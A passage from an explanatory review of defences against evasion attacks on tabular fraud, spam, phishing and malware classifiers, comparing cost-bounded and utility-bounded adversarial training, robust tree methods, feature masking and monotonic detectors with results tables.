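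On HomeCredit, the largest budget in cost-bounded training was $4,000, while a utility-bounded attacker who wants a $10,000 profit from a $500,000 loan can spend $490,000. This attacker can buy credit score improvements at $10,000 each, which were too expensive to appear in cost-bounded training. On IEEE-CIS, $30 covers every possible change. The difference between the two datasets may therefore come largely from budgets that were too small on HomeCredit, and only partly from treating every row alike.

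A larger fixed budget wouldn't necessarily be better. It would train the network to protect small loans as thoroughly as large ones, and accuracy had already fallen to 0.63 at a budget of $4,000. Utility-bounded training avoids some of that loss in accuracy by not protecting the less valuable loans.

### When the attacker can change the amount

All these tests assume that the attacker can't change the gain. Kireev and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a further test on IEEE-CIS, where fraudsters could also change the transaction amount. Raising it by $1 cost them $1.

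Attacks on undefended models gave much the same results as they had with a fixed gain, and cost-bounded training also behaved as before. Utility-bounded training still protected models better than no defence, but the amount of protection showed no clear trend with the margin. Some models trained with high margins were more robust than models trained with low ones, although higher margins should make models weaker.

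Kireev and colleagues suspect that this happened because training assumed a constant gain. The simulated attacker never altered the amount, so training did not push the network to rely on it less, and may even have made it rely on it more. A stricter margin could therefore make a fraud detector less accurate without making it safer.

The test was also fairly easy, because each dollar added to a payment cost the attacker a dollar. Raising a $267 payment to $300 adds $33 to both the gain and the cost, so the fraudster's profit doesn't change. Someone with a stolen card doesn't normally bear that cost, so a larger payment is worth more to them. None of the defended models was tested against such an attacker.

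In a real fraud system, changing the amount would also change other columns, because banks often calculate features from a customer's history, such as average spending over the past week. The experiments avoid features that depend on each other. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) includes these dependencies by letting the attacker change the raw features and recalculating the rest during training. On a card fraud dataset, this defence lowered performance by 4% to 7% when there was no attack. Without it, attacks lowered performance by 30% in the mildest case and left the model no better than random guessing in the worst. Dependencies between features therefore don't rule out adversarial training. However, this study used a different method, so it doesn't show how the utility-bounded version would perform.

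### A tighter region

Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed two weaknesses in the original relaxation. They assign a separate cost to each change between categories and make it infinite if the change is impossible, such as switching to a new address at a domain that no longer accepts users. They also require the columns of each categorical feature to be non-negative and add up to 1. This prevents the simulated attacker from submitting a full Visa and a full MasterCard at once, or a device value of 60, though it still allows half of each card.

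Cat-PGD, a version of PGD, alternates between two projections after each step. One returns each feature's columns to a valid mixture of categories, and the other brings the total cost back within the budget. Numeric features have to become categories first, so each one is divided into 10 ranges.

On three datasets, cost-bounded TabNet models trained with the new relaxation were more accurate in every setting than those trained with the old one, both with and without an attack. The gain was larger without an attack. On IEEE-CIS, accuracy fell steeply for budgets below $1, where the attacker can start to afford cheap email addresses, and then stayed level until the budget covered more expensive ones. Accuracy should follow this pattern if the region matches the attacker's real options. The result also supports the suspicion that the original models lost accuracy to attacks that nobody could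 carry out.

The next table shows the percentage of rows TabNet classified correctly with and without Cat-PGD training. BAF contains a million credit applications, some of them fraudulent, and Credit contains about 20 million simulated card transactions.

| Dataset and budget | No defence: not attacked | No defence: attacked | Cat-PGD: not attacked | Cat-PGD: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 79.0 | 40.1 | 74.9 | 72.6 |
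| BAF, $1 | 75.5 | 48.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| Credit, $100 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 72.6 |

On the first two datasets, the defence lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by more than 20. On Credit, it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 10 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2. One reason is that the undefended model was already fairly hard to evade, since changing the location of a purchase meant travelling there at an assumed cost of 10 cents per kilometre. In this case, a bank that expected few attacks would probably be better off without the defence.

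Large budgets also made training unstable. On IEEE-CIS with a $100 budget, accuracy under attack rose from 51.5% after the first pass to 61.2% after 15 passes, then fell to 52.1% after 30. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues dealt with this by training for fewer passes.

### Is utility-bounded training the safer default?

Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective should choose utility-bounded training. They base this on comparisons between models of similar accuracy. Utility-bounded training consistently left utility-bounded attackers with less profit. Against cost-bounded attackers, cost-bounded training did better when the attacker's budget was small, and utility-bounded training did better when it was large.

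This method is a reasonable starting point, particularly where the stakes vary as much as they do with loans. The HomeCredit model with a $1 million margin is strong evidence for it, because it improved robustness with no visible downside. The method also needs little extra work once a defender has a list of prices, since the gain is often a column the bank already has.

The evidence isn't strong enough to support a general rule. Measuring average profit favours any defence that concentrates on the most valuable rows, even if many small attacks still get through. Kireev and colleagues tested only one type of network, on two datasets, with prices that they describe as hypothetical. They claimed success on two datasets in a workshop abstract about the same work, and the third dataset in the conference paper adds no evidence on defences. This is still more evidence than is usual in the field.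 According to *The Forgotten Domain*, a blog post about a literature review, researchers test most attacks on tabular models on a single dataset and only against undefended models.

The results also depend more on the dataset than the conclusion suggests. On IEEE-CIS, the strictest utility-bounded models were no better than masking three features, so only the looser margins support utility-bounded training there. On HomeCredit, the attacker's gain is the whole loan, which makes attackers richer than most real applicants and may exaggerate the weakness of cost-bounded training.

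The comparison also used the older relaxation. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained only cost-bounded models with the tighter relaxation and left utility-bounded models to future work. It improved cost-bounded training in every setting they tried, so the gap between the two defences could be smaller than the original results suggest. The gap could also stay the same, because a tighter relaxation would help utility-bounded training too.

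## How are decision-tree models defended when features differ in cost?

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. A random forest averages many independently grown trees, while boosting adds up trees grown one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Fraud and credit teams often use these models because they tend to be more accurate than neural networks on tabular data. On the IEEE-CIS fraud data, for example, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.6% for an undefended random forest and 79.0% for TabNet, a neural network. However, PGD-based training doesn't work on tree models because their scores change only in jumps.

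An exact attack on trees turns the model into an integer program and finds the lowest-cost evasion. It takes up to an hour per row, which is far too slow for adversarial training, so most defences change how the trees grow.

### An interval for each feature and direction

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, rate the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. Their main example is detecting spam links on Twitter, where one feature counts the tweets an account has posted. Lowering the count has a negligible cost, but raising it has a medium cost because an unusually active account attracts attention. Another feature measures how far a link's redirections travel around the world. Spammers can easily lengthen this route, but shortening it is hard because they use whatever compromised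 machines they can get.

The defender then turns the ratings into an interval of values that the attacker can reach:

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j]

Here l_j is the largest decrease in feature j and h_j is the largest increase. Lower-cost changes get wider limits. In one setting, the limit is 9% of the feature's range for negligible costs, 6% for low costs and 3% for medium and high costs. If a link's redirection distance is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can move it to any value between 0.47 and 0.59. The intervals can also depend on the row, so a defender can allow changes to spam rows and keep legitimate rows fixed.

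### A split worked by hand

To grow a tree, a program tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that best separates the classes. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group where a share p of the rows are spam. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture. The impurity of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of rows on each.

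Suppose a spam filter uses only the number of domains a link passes through. Four legitimate links have counts of 1, 2, 3 and 7, and four spam links have counts of 8, 8, 9 and 9. Spammers can remove up to two domains, and legitimate users change nothing. The impurity before any split is 0.5.

| Threshold | Impurity without an attack | Spam links that can cross | Impurity in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
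| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |

An ordinary tree splits at 7.5, which separates the classes perfectly. But every spammer can reduce their count to 7 or fewer domains, which puts all eight links on the same side and makes the split useless. A threshold of 5 puts one legitimate link on the spam side. That side holds five of the eight rows and has an impurity of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the overall impurity is 0.20. The attack doesn't change this figure because no spammer can get below 6, so the robust tree splits at 5.

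If removing domains were too expensive for any spammer, the robust tree would also split at 7.5. The cost rating therefore determines whether the defender has to give up the more accurate split.

With more data, finding the worst case becomes difficult. If 20 rows can end up on either side of a split, there are about a million possible arrangements. Chen and colleagues go through these rows one at a time and put each on the side that makes the split worse, though this doesn't guarantee finding the worst arrangement. Robust Trees, a 2019 defence by a different group, considers only four arrangements, such as moving every uncertain row to the left. On four standard datasets, the row-by-row method found a worse arrangement than Robust Trees did in 93% of cases on average, so it trains against a stronger attacker.

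### What the spam experiment found

The Twitter data contains about 187,000 malicious tweets and 236,000 benign ones, with 25 features. Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees with 19 sets of intervals and attacked them with the exact method. The attacker minimised the total cost of the changes, each measured as a fraction of the feature's range. In the version below, changes with negligible, low and medium costs have weights of 1, 2 and 4, and high-cost changes are impossible.

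| Model | Accuracy | Benign tweets flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Robust Trees, 3% limit on every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Robust Trees, 5% limit | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Robust Trees, 10% limit | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware model M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| Cost-aware model M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
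| Cost-aware model M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 0.109 |

The main result is that M2 increases the cost of evasion 10.6-fold. M6 is the best evidence for using costs, because it is more accurate than the Robust Trees model with a 3% limit, flags half as many benign tweets and is harder to evade.

The advantage doesn't hold at every level of accuracy. With limits of 5% and 10%, Robust Trees had a higher evasion cost than any of the 19 cost-aware models under all four sets of weights Chen and colleagues tried. M13 has about the same accuracy as the 5% model and flags fewer benign tweets, but its evasion cost is lower. The results therefore support cost-aware intervals mainly for a defender who can't accept much loss of accuracy. Robust Trees also uses both a different kind of limit and a different way of choosing splits, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

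The 10.6-fold increase also starts from a very low base. A cost of 0.106 equals moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range, which a spammer might still find easy. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports that low-cost features are a weakness in phishing detectors too. M2 also raises the number of false alarms on the 71,070 benign tweets in the test set from about 630 to about 2,900.

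Wider intervals don't reliably increase protection. In the group of models that includes M2, making the intervals about 2.7 times as wide reduced the average cost of evasion from 0.106 to 0.034 and lowered accuracy to 93.85%. A defender has to try several widths, even if the cost ratings are right.

### Rewriting rules and a budget

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker with a list of rewriting rules and a budget K. Each rule specifies a feature, the values it applies to, how much the attacker can add or subtract, and the cost of doing so. The attacker can combine and repeat rules in any order until the budget runs out.

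In their census example, claiming never to have married costs a divorced person 1 unit. Lowering the stated level of education by one step costs 20, adding up to $2,000 of capital gains costs 50, and adding up to four working hours a week costs 100. Someone with 120 units can add the hours and lower their stated education by one step, or add $4,000 of capital gains, but can't do both.

For each possible split, Treant finds the rows that the attacker can send to either side and counts the larger of each row's two possible errors. It then chooses the leaf predictions that minimise the total. For most common loss functions this problem is convex, so a numerical solver can handle it without listing every way the attacker could divide those rows between the two sides.

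Another problem is that the attacker's best choice can change as the tree grows. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with seven numerically labeled rows and squared-error loss. After the first split, the left leaf predicts −1.5 and the right leaf predicts 1.6. The attacker can send a row with a true value of 0 to either side. The loss would be 1.5² = 2.25 on the left and 1.6² = 2.56 on the right, so the program treats the row as going right.

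The program next splits the right leaf, and the row falls into a new leaf that predicts 1. The row's error there is only 1, so the attacker now does better by leaving it on the left. The program has therefore fitted the new leaf to a row that won't be there, and the total worst-case loss rises from 3.70 to 3.75 despite the extra split.

Treant prevents this with a property called attack invariance. Whenever a split replaces a leaf, one of the two new leaves must still be among the attacker's best choices for each row that the program placed in the old leaf. In the example, this forces the new leaf to predict 1.5 instead of 1. The row's error is then 2.25 on both sides, so the attacker gains nothing by switching, and the total worst-case loss falls to 3.00.

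Calzavara and colleagues compared random forests of Treant trees with Robust Trees and with adversarial boosting, which adds altered rows to the training data before growing each new tree. The table shows each method's area under the ROC curve (AUC) when attacked with the largest budget for each dataset. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive row above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

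| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust Trees | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Calzavara and colleagues attacked the models with an exhaustive search, so missed evasions shouldn't distort the figures. The costs are less convincing because their units are arbitrary and the researchers chose which features to attack by exploring the data.

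Exhaustive testing also becomes impractical for larger models. Checking the robustness of a tree ensemble is NP-hard in general, but *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara and Prezza, 2023) identifies a restricted class of ensembles that can be checked in polynomial time. In the paper's tests, checking took seconds on ordinary hardware, but the restricted ensembles lost some accuracy on unattacked data.

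### Can intervals express a total budget?

Kireev and colleagues object that independent limits on each feature can't represent the total cost of an attack. Suppose two features each cost $1 per unit to change and the attacker has $10. Limits of 10 units on each feature would allow changes costing $20. Limits of 5 units would keep the total within $10, but would exclude an attacker who spends all $10 on one feature.

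This objection applies to how Chen and colleagues train their trees. A single split tests only one feature, so an interval can describe the attacker accurately there. Further down the tree, the rows have passed tests on several features, and the simulated attacker can change all of them without running out of money. Chen and colleagues claim that their intervals are as expressive as Treant's rules, but no pair of independent intervals can represent the $10 budget above. They leave a total budget for each cost category to future work. The objection doesn't affect their evaluation, where the attacker minimises the total cost.

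Treant's attacker has a total budget. The training program records how much the attacker has already spent on each row and allows only the remainder at later splits. Kireev and colleagues' summary of related work lists a method by Calzavara and colleagues under per-feature constraints, but that description doesn't fit how Treant treats a single tree.

Treant grows each tree in a forest separately, so the simulated attacker starts with a full budget for every tree. It could spend 100 units changing working hours to fool one tree and another 100 changing capital gains to fool the next, though a real attacker with 120 units couldn't do both. This makes the defence too cautious rather than too weak, and may reduce accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues report only a slight loss of accuracy when there is no attack, and plan to make each tree take account of the others.

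Treant also gives every row the same budget, so it defends against a cost-bounded attacker rather than a utility-bounded one. Since it already tracks how much of the budget is used on each row, giving each row its own budget looks like a small change, but the Treant paper doesn't test this.

### Attacks on features that the attacker can't edit

In the work described so far, the attacker edits the columns the model reads. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, by Melo, Bravo and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also covers columns that banks calculate from a customer's history.

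When the simulated fraudster changes a raw field, the program updates these columns to match. For example, if a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including the current $100 payment, reducing that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. Switching to a new card resets the payment count to 1. Moving a payment to another time is harder to handle because it changes which other payments fall within the past hour or day.

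Recalculating all the effects exactly would be too slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate some of them. A merchant's monthly payment count barely depends on one payment, so they look up the average count for the new time. For features based on only a few payments, they train separate models to predict the new value. They discard the features these models predict badly, which didn't significantly reduce the fraud detector's accuracy.

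The costs come from interviews with fraud experts and add up to 100 if the fraudster makes every possible change in full. Changing the network costs 3, the location 4, the time up to 18 and the amount up to 26. A new card number costs 33, or 49 if the other card details change too. The method limits the attacker's total cost, so it also avoids the objection to independent intervals.

Adversarial training works here because boosting adds trees one after another. The program attacks a small share of the fraudulent payments, adds more trees to correct the resulting errors, and attacks the updated model. To find an attack, it tries changes to every field, keeps the change that lowers the fraud score most, and repeats within the cost limit.

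Melo and colleagues used about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and about 250 calculated features. They measured how well the model ranks fraud above legitimate payments while flagging at most 1% of the legitimate ones. On this measure, the defence lowers performance by 4% to 7% when there is no attack and prevents a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks.

As a rough guide, a 7% loss in normal use is worth accepting if about one in five frauds would otherwise be a successful moderate attack. For a 4% loss, the figure is closer to one in nine.

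Of these experiments, this one has the most realistic data and features, but the dataset is private, so nobody outside the company can easily repeat it. The attacks used to test the models rely on the same estimated features as the training, so errors in the estimates could make the defence look better than it is.

### Passing robustness from a neural network to trees

Another approach changes how the data represents categories but keeps the same tree-growing algorithm. An embedding replaces each category with a list of numbers learned by a neural network. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues train embeddings that give similar numbers to categories an attacker can swap at low cost, then use them as inputs to ordinary trees.

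1. Train a neural network while alternating between two kinds of update. One adjusts the embeddings on rows altered by Cat-PGD, the cost-bounded attack for categorical data. The other adjusts the rest of the network on unaltered rows.
2. Merge embeddings that lie very close together, giving all the categories in a group the same average values.
3. Train a random forest or boosted trees on the merged embeddings with a standard library.

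Merging embeddings matters because a tree can put a threshold between any two different values, however close. If gmail.com and yahoo.com addresses have identical embeddings, the tree can't distinguish them, so a fraudster gains nothing by switching. An expensive domain can keep its own embedding and remain useful for detecting fraud.

The next table shows the percentage of rows classified correctly, using the same datasets and budgets as the TabNet experiments. LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted trees.

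| Dataset and model | No defence: not attacked | No defence: attacked | Robust embeddings: not attacked | Robust embeddings: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, random forest | 83.6 | 48.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| IEEE-CIS, LightGBM | 81.2 | 53.9 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| BAF, random forest | 72.3 | 42.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| BAF, LightGBM | 74.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Credit, random forest | 78.0 | 55.2 | 73.4 | 66.7 |
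| Credit, LightGBM | 83.1 | 69.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |

On IEEE-CIS, both tree models do better, with and without an attack, than TabNet trained directly with Cat-PGD. On BAF, TabNet still leads LightGBM by about three points. The defence is least useful on Credit, where CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, loses 3.6 points of accuracy without an attack and gains only 0.2 under attack.

A separate test on BAF shows that the embeddings and the merging are both necessary. Without merging, a set of very simple boosted trees classified 48.3% of rows correctly under attack, barely more than the 46.8% with no defence. Moderate merging raised this to 70.9%, with ordinary accuracy of 71.6%. Merging random embeddings by the same amount gave only 44.7% under attack. The setting in the main results merges more categories and does worse on both measures, so tuning could improve some of the BAF figures above.

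The method also trains quickly. On IEEE-CIS, the embeddings took 9.5 minutes to train and the simple trees a few seconds more, while a defence based on L1 distance took almost four hours to train the same kind of trees.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues say that no existing algorithm could train trees against an attacker with this kind of budget. Treant comes closer than this suggests, since its rules can assign a cost to each switch between categories and limit the total. But its largest test dataset had about 45,000 rows, compared with about 600,000 in IEEE-CIS, and Kireev and colleagues describe such methods as often very slow. They didn't include Treant in their experiments, so it isn't clear which defence would do better on a dataset that both can handle.

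On IEEE-CIS and BAF, the random forest has the same accuracy with and without an attack. Merging may have removed nearly every distinction the attacker could exploit, which would make the model similar to one trained without the attackable features. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't test trees with those features masked, so their results don't show how much useful information the embeddings preserve.

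## When is it better to drop a feature than to defend it?

On the TwitterBot bot-detection dataset, dropping the features an attacker can change barely reduces accuracy. Kireev and colleagues used 19 features of each account, and their undefended model classified 77.5% of accounts correctly, compared with 77.3% for the masked-feature baseline, which ignores every changeable feature. Masking therefore adds about two mistakes per 1,000 accounts and leaves the attacker with nothing useful to change.

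Attackers with $1,000 evaded the undefended models on about 80% of accounts. Those models relied on features that could have been removed with little loss of accuracy. To find out how much accuracy a feature adds, a defender has to retrain the model without it and measure the loss.

Any other defence has to be more accurate than the masked model and harder to evade than the undefended one. On TwitterBot, the masked and undefended models differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points, so another defence could gain almost no accuracy over masking. The gap is much wider on IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit.

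Masking protects only against changes to the masked features, but a defender doesn't have to mask every feature an attacker could change. On IEEE-CIS, a fraudster with less than $20 can change only the device and the email address, so masking those two would stop that attacker and let the model keep using the card type. Kireev and colleagues tested masking only with all three features removed. Research on phishing shows what can happen when a defender drops most, but not all, of the features that are cheap to change.

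### Thirty features of a phishing site

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, by Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, uses a public dataset of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of which are phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, each of which can be −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate). The attacker can only move a feature towards 1, for example by removing a suspicious link.

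The cost of a change depends on how long it takes. A change costs one unit if a phisher can make it within a day and four units if it takes weeks. This scale suits phishing because most campaigns are over within three days.

| Type of feature | Examples | Cost of moving up one step | Cost of moving from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | links, forms, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | length of domain registration | 3 | 6 |
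| Infrastructure | domain age, traffic, DNS record | 4 | 8 |

Under a stricter version of the costs, the attacker cannot raise any infrastructure feature to 1 but can still raise one from −1 to 0.

Allagan and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. They then took 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught and used uniform-cost search to find the minimal evasion cost m(x) of each, up to a total of 18 units. They summarise the results with two further measures:

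- the survival rate S(B), which is the share of detected phishing sites with m(x) > B
- the concentration index RCI₃, which is the share of all edits that fall on the three most-edited features.

If the cheapest evasions take 200 edits in total and 170 of them change the same three features, RCI₃ is 0.85.

### What dropping 22 features achieved

All four models had an AUC of at least 0.979 before the attack. But the median minimal evasion cost was 2 for each model, the cost of changing a single surface feature from suspicious to legitimate. With a budget of 4, the attacker could evade detection on at least about 97% of sites. The concentration index ranged from 0.82 for one of the boosted-tree models to 0.96 for logistic regression. For the other boosted-tree model, the three most-edited features were the page's links, its certificate and the way its forms handle data.

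Allagan and colleagues also trained models on smaller sets of features. One set had eight features, which mostly describe infrastructure but include the certificate, and another had seven surface features.

| Features and costs | Accuracy | Median evasion cost | Sites with no possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| All 30, strict costs | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% |
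| Eight, strict costs | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17–19% for the others |
| Seven surface features | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 0% |

The medians cover only the sites that the attacker can evade detection on.

Under the ordinary costs, dropping 22 features, which included most of the low-cost ones, lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points and left the median evasion cost at 2. The median did not rise because the models still used the certificate feature, and a phisher can get a certificate free within a day. Nearly all the lowest-cost evasions of these models began by changing that feature.

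The certificate is also the reason evasion is impossible on 17% to 19% of sites. When a site's certificate already looks legitimate, the attacker can't improve it, and the strict costs rule out most of the alternatives. The attack is no more expensive on the other sites.

Dropping the certificate too would leave only infrastructure features, so any evasion would cost at least 4 units by construction. Allagan and colleagues didn't train such a model, so its accuracy is unknown. When they raised the cost of changing the certificate to that of a semi-domain feature, the median evasion cost for the eight-feature boosted trees rose from 2 to 3. With all 30 features it stayed at 2, because the attacker switched to other surface features.

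The exact figures may not carry over to a modern detector because the dataset dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals, such as how a page's scripts behave. The attack also treats the features as independent, although some describe the same links on the same page, so some of these evasions may be impossible to build. But a real phisher could add harmless-looking content, which this attack doesn't allow.

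### Is there a cost floor for every classifier?

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the costs of the features matter more than the choice of model. They support this with a proposition. Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest possible change to one feature, and suppose that a share α of the detected phishing sites can get past the classifier with one change at that cost. Then

share of sites with m(x) ≤ c_min is at least α

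If α is at least one half, the median evasion cost is at most c_min, because a site that needs only one change costing c_min has a minimal evasion cost of at most c_min.

The proposition is correct, but it doesn't set a limit for every classifier, because α depends on the classifier. In the experiment with all 30 features, at least a quarter of the sites had an evasion cost of 1 under logistic regression, while the lower quartile for each of the other three models was 2.

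The proposition's claim about the median also doesn't apply to the main result. Allagan and colleagues report an α of 0.31 for the full feature set, which is less than half, and the observed median of 2 is above the lowest cost of 1. Of the five combinations of features and costs for which they report α, only the one with the seven surface features has a value above one half, at 0.62. Its median is 1, as the proposition requires.

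A masked model can avoid the supposed floor. It receives all 30 features but ignores the surface ones, so no surface change can affect its decision and every evasion costs at least 3. The attacker has the same options at the same costs, but α is zero. Allagan and colleagues would probably count this as a change to the features. But a model can also rely a little less on low-cost features without ignoring them, which is what adversarial training is meant to achieve.

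They found that four ordinary training methods produce similarly fragile phishing detectors, but they didn't train any of their models adversarially, so their results don't show that training can't help. On Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues' cost-aware trees raised the average cost of evasion about tenfold without dropping any features.

### Letting evidence count in one direction

A defender can also keep a feature but restrict how the model uses it. Suppose a malware detector gives a program 3 points for encrypting the user's files, subtracts 1 point for each of several common code libraries it loads, and flags any program that scores above 1. Ransomware that loads two of these libraries without using them drops from 3 points to 1 and is not flagged. If the detector could never subtract points, loading libraries would not lower the ransomware's score.

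A classifier with this property is monotonic. If x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x, then a monotonic malware score satisfies

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A monotonic filter's score never falls when a feature increases, so an attacker who can only increase features cannot lower it. The spammer in the 2004 experiment, who added words, would have gained nothing against such a filter.

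Additions have zero cost and removals have infinite cost, an asymmetry that no norm can express. The guarantee holds for any number of additions, so there is no attack budget to estimate.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this to Windows programs. They examined 13 categories of yes-or-no features and dropped those that an attacker could easily change in both directions without breaking the malware, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept features that are hard to change in at least one direction, which left eight categories and about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

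Incer and colleagues also redesigned some features to make them suitable. For example, malware authors often use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. Switching packers is easy, but giving up packing makes the malware easier to recognise. The researchers therefore replaced the separate feature for each packer with a single feature that records whether the program uses any packer. Removing a digital signature is easy and getting one from a trusted company is hard, so they set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing rather than when it is present.

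### The price in detection

Incer and colleagues trained on older scans and tested on newer ones, using a collection of 1.1 million programs. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware and an ordinary one detected 74.6%. They call this loss of about 13 points the "cost of security", and it ranged from 8 to 20 points over the five test periods. The ordinary classifier also had all 200,000 features, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the monotonic rule from the effect of dropping features.

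The loss in performance depends heavily on the data. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic boosted trees averaged 99% accuracy on a small set of PDF files, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary neural network. But their false positive rate was just under 2%, compared with 0.07% for the network, which could mean many more false alarms for an office that receives thousands of files a day.

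Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found that monotonicity reduced detection performance much more on Android apps. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play and measured F1, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. Ordinary boosted trees had an F1 of 38.1% and monotonic ones 23.9%, a relative loss of 37%. None of the paper's five attacks, which all add harmless code, got any detected malware past a monotonic model, while the strongest attack evaded most of the ordinary detectors almost every time.

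Part of the loss is unavoidable because a monotonic detector must score a harmless app at least as high as a malicious one if the harmless app has every feature of the malicious app plus others. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every feature.

Their own detector, MalSets, therefore uses them all. It uses a text model to turn each feature's name into numbers, so it can handle names that weren't in the training data. A small neural network converts these numbers into 200 signals per feature, and MalSets keeps only the highest value of each signal across the whole app. If an app's highest value for one signal is 0.8, adding a feature with a value of 0.3 leaves it at 0.8, but adding one with a value of 0.9 raises it to 0.9. The final score gives every signal a weight of zero or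 more, so adding features can't lower the score. Only this last step has to be monotonic, so the earlier network can learn complicated patterns.

MalSets had an F1 of 38.4%, about the same as ordinary boosted trees. Removing the monotonic restriction raised its F1 to 48.1%, so the guarantee still lowers the F1 this design can reach by about a fifth.

A defender can also combine the two approaches. Incer and colleagues built a hybrid that flags a program if either a monotonic or an ordinary classifier does. At a false positive rate of about 1%, it detected 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier caught 56%, and attackers can't evade it with the easy changes. Detection of the other 17% depends on the ordinary classifier, so it is vulnerable to those changes. The hybrid looks like a better choice than a purely monotonic detector when many attackers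 make no effort to evade.

### When a one-way rule amounts to masking

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, describe two ways to guarantee robustness. A defender can use any classifier with only features that are hard to change, or a monotonic classifier with features that the attacker can only increase. They reject the first option for malware because an attacker can alter almost any feature by adding useless material to a program.

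They also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one after a suitable transformation of its features. Their proof builds the new features from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so a defender can't use it to find one. Sometimes the right transformation is simple. If an attacker can replace one system command with an equivalent, the detector can count both commands together, so the swap has no effect.

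A monotonic model's guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can remove incriminating features. Microsoft explains in its account of these models that an attacker must remove such features to evade one. Incer and colleagues expect removal to cost more than adding harmless content, but they don't estimate the cost. Herzog and colleagues don't test removal.

Monotonicity constraints are much less useful when bad evidence is easy to hide. The phishing attacker described above hides it by replacing suspicious links with ordinary ones. If better-looking links could never lower the phishing score, the detector would have no sensible use for that feature. A lender has the same problem with stated income. A higher income normally suggests a lower risk of default, but if applicants can easily exaggerate it, the constraint would prevent the model from counting it in their favour.

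In card fraud, device type has no safe direction either, because a fraudster can switch from an Android phone to an iPhone or back. The practical choice for such a feature is between masking it and using adversarial training, depending on how much accuracy the model loses without the feature.

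## Does training on norm-bounded examples protect against realistic attacks anyway?

A defender could accept every criticism of norms and still train on norm-bounded examples. PGD is fast, works on any neural network and doesn't require estimates of what each feature change costs an attacker. If a model trained on unrealistic examples also resists real fraudsters, it doesn't matter much that the threat model was wrong.

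There is a good reason to expect some protection. Let R be all the rows that a real attacker can produce and afford, and let B be all the rows within the norm limit. If B contains the whole of R, then

max of ℓ over R ≤ max of ℓ over B

where ℓ is the loss. A model with a low worst-case loss on B is therefore safe from the real attacker too. Kireev and colleagues use the same reasoning when they train against fraudsters who buy half a card. It no longer holds if some realistic changes are too large for B, or if PGD misses the worst rows inside B. A limit large enough to contain R may also contain so many impossible rows that the model loses too much accuracy.

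A researcher can test this by running the same realistic attack against three models: one trained on norm-bounded examples, one trained on the realistic attack, and one undefended. Norm-based training passes if it protects about as well as realistic training and loses no more ordinary accuracy. It fails if the model does no better than the undefended one. The comparison has to include ordinary accuracy because a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade.

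### Botnets, text and malware

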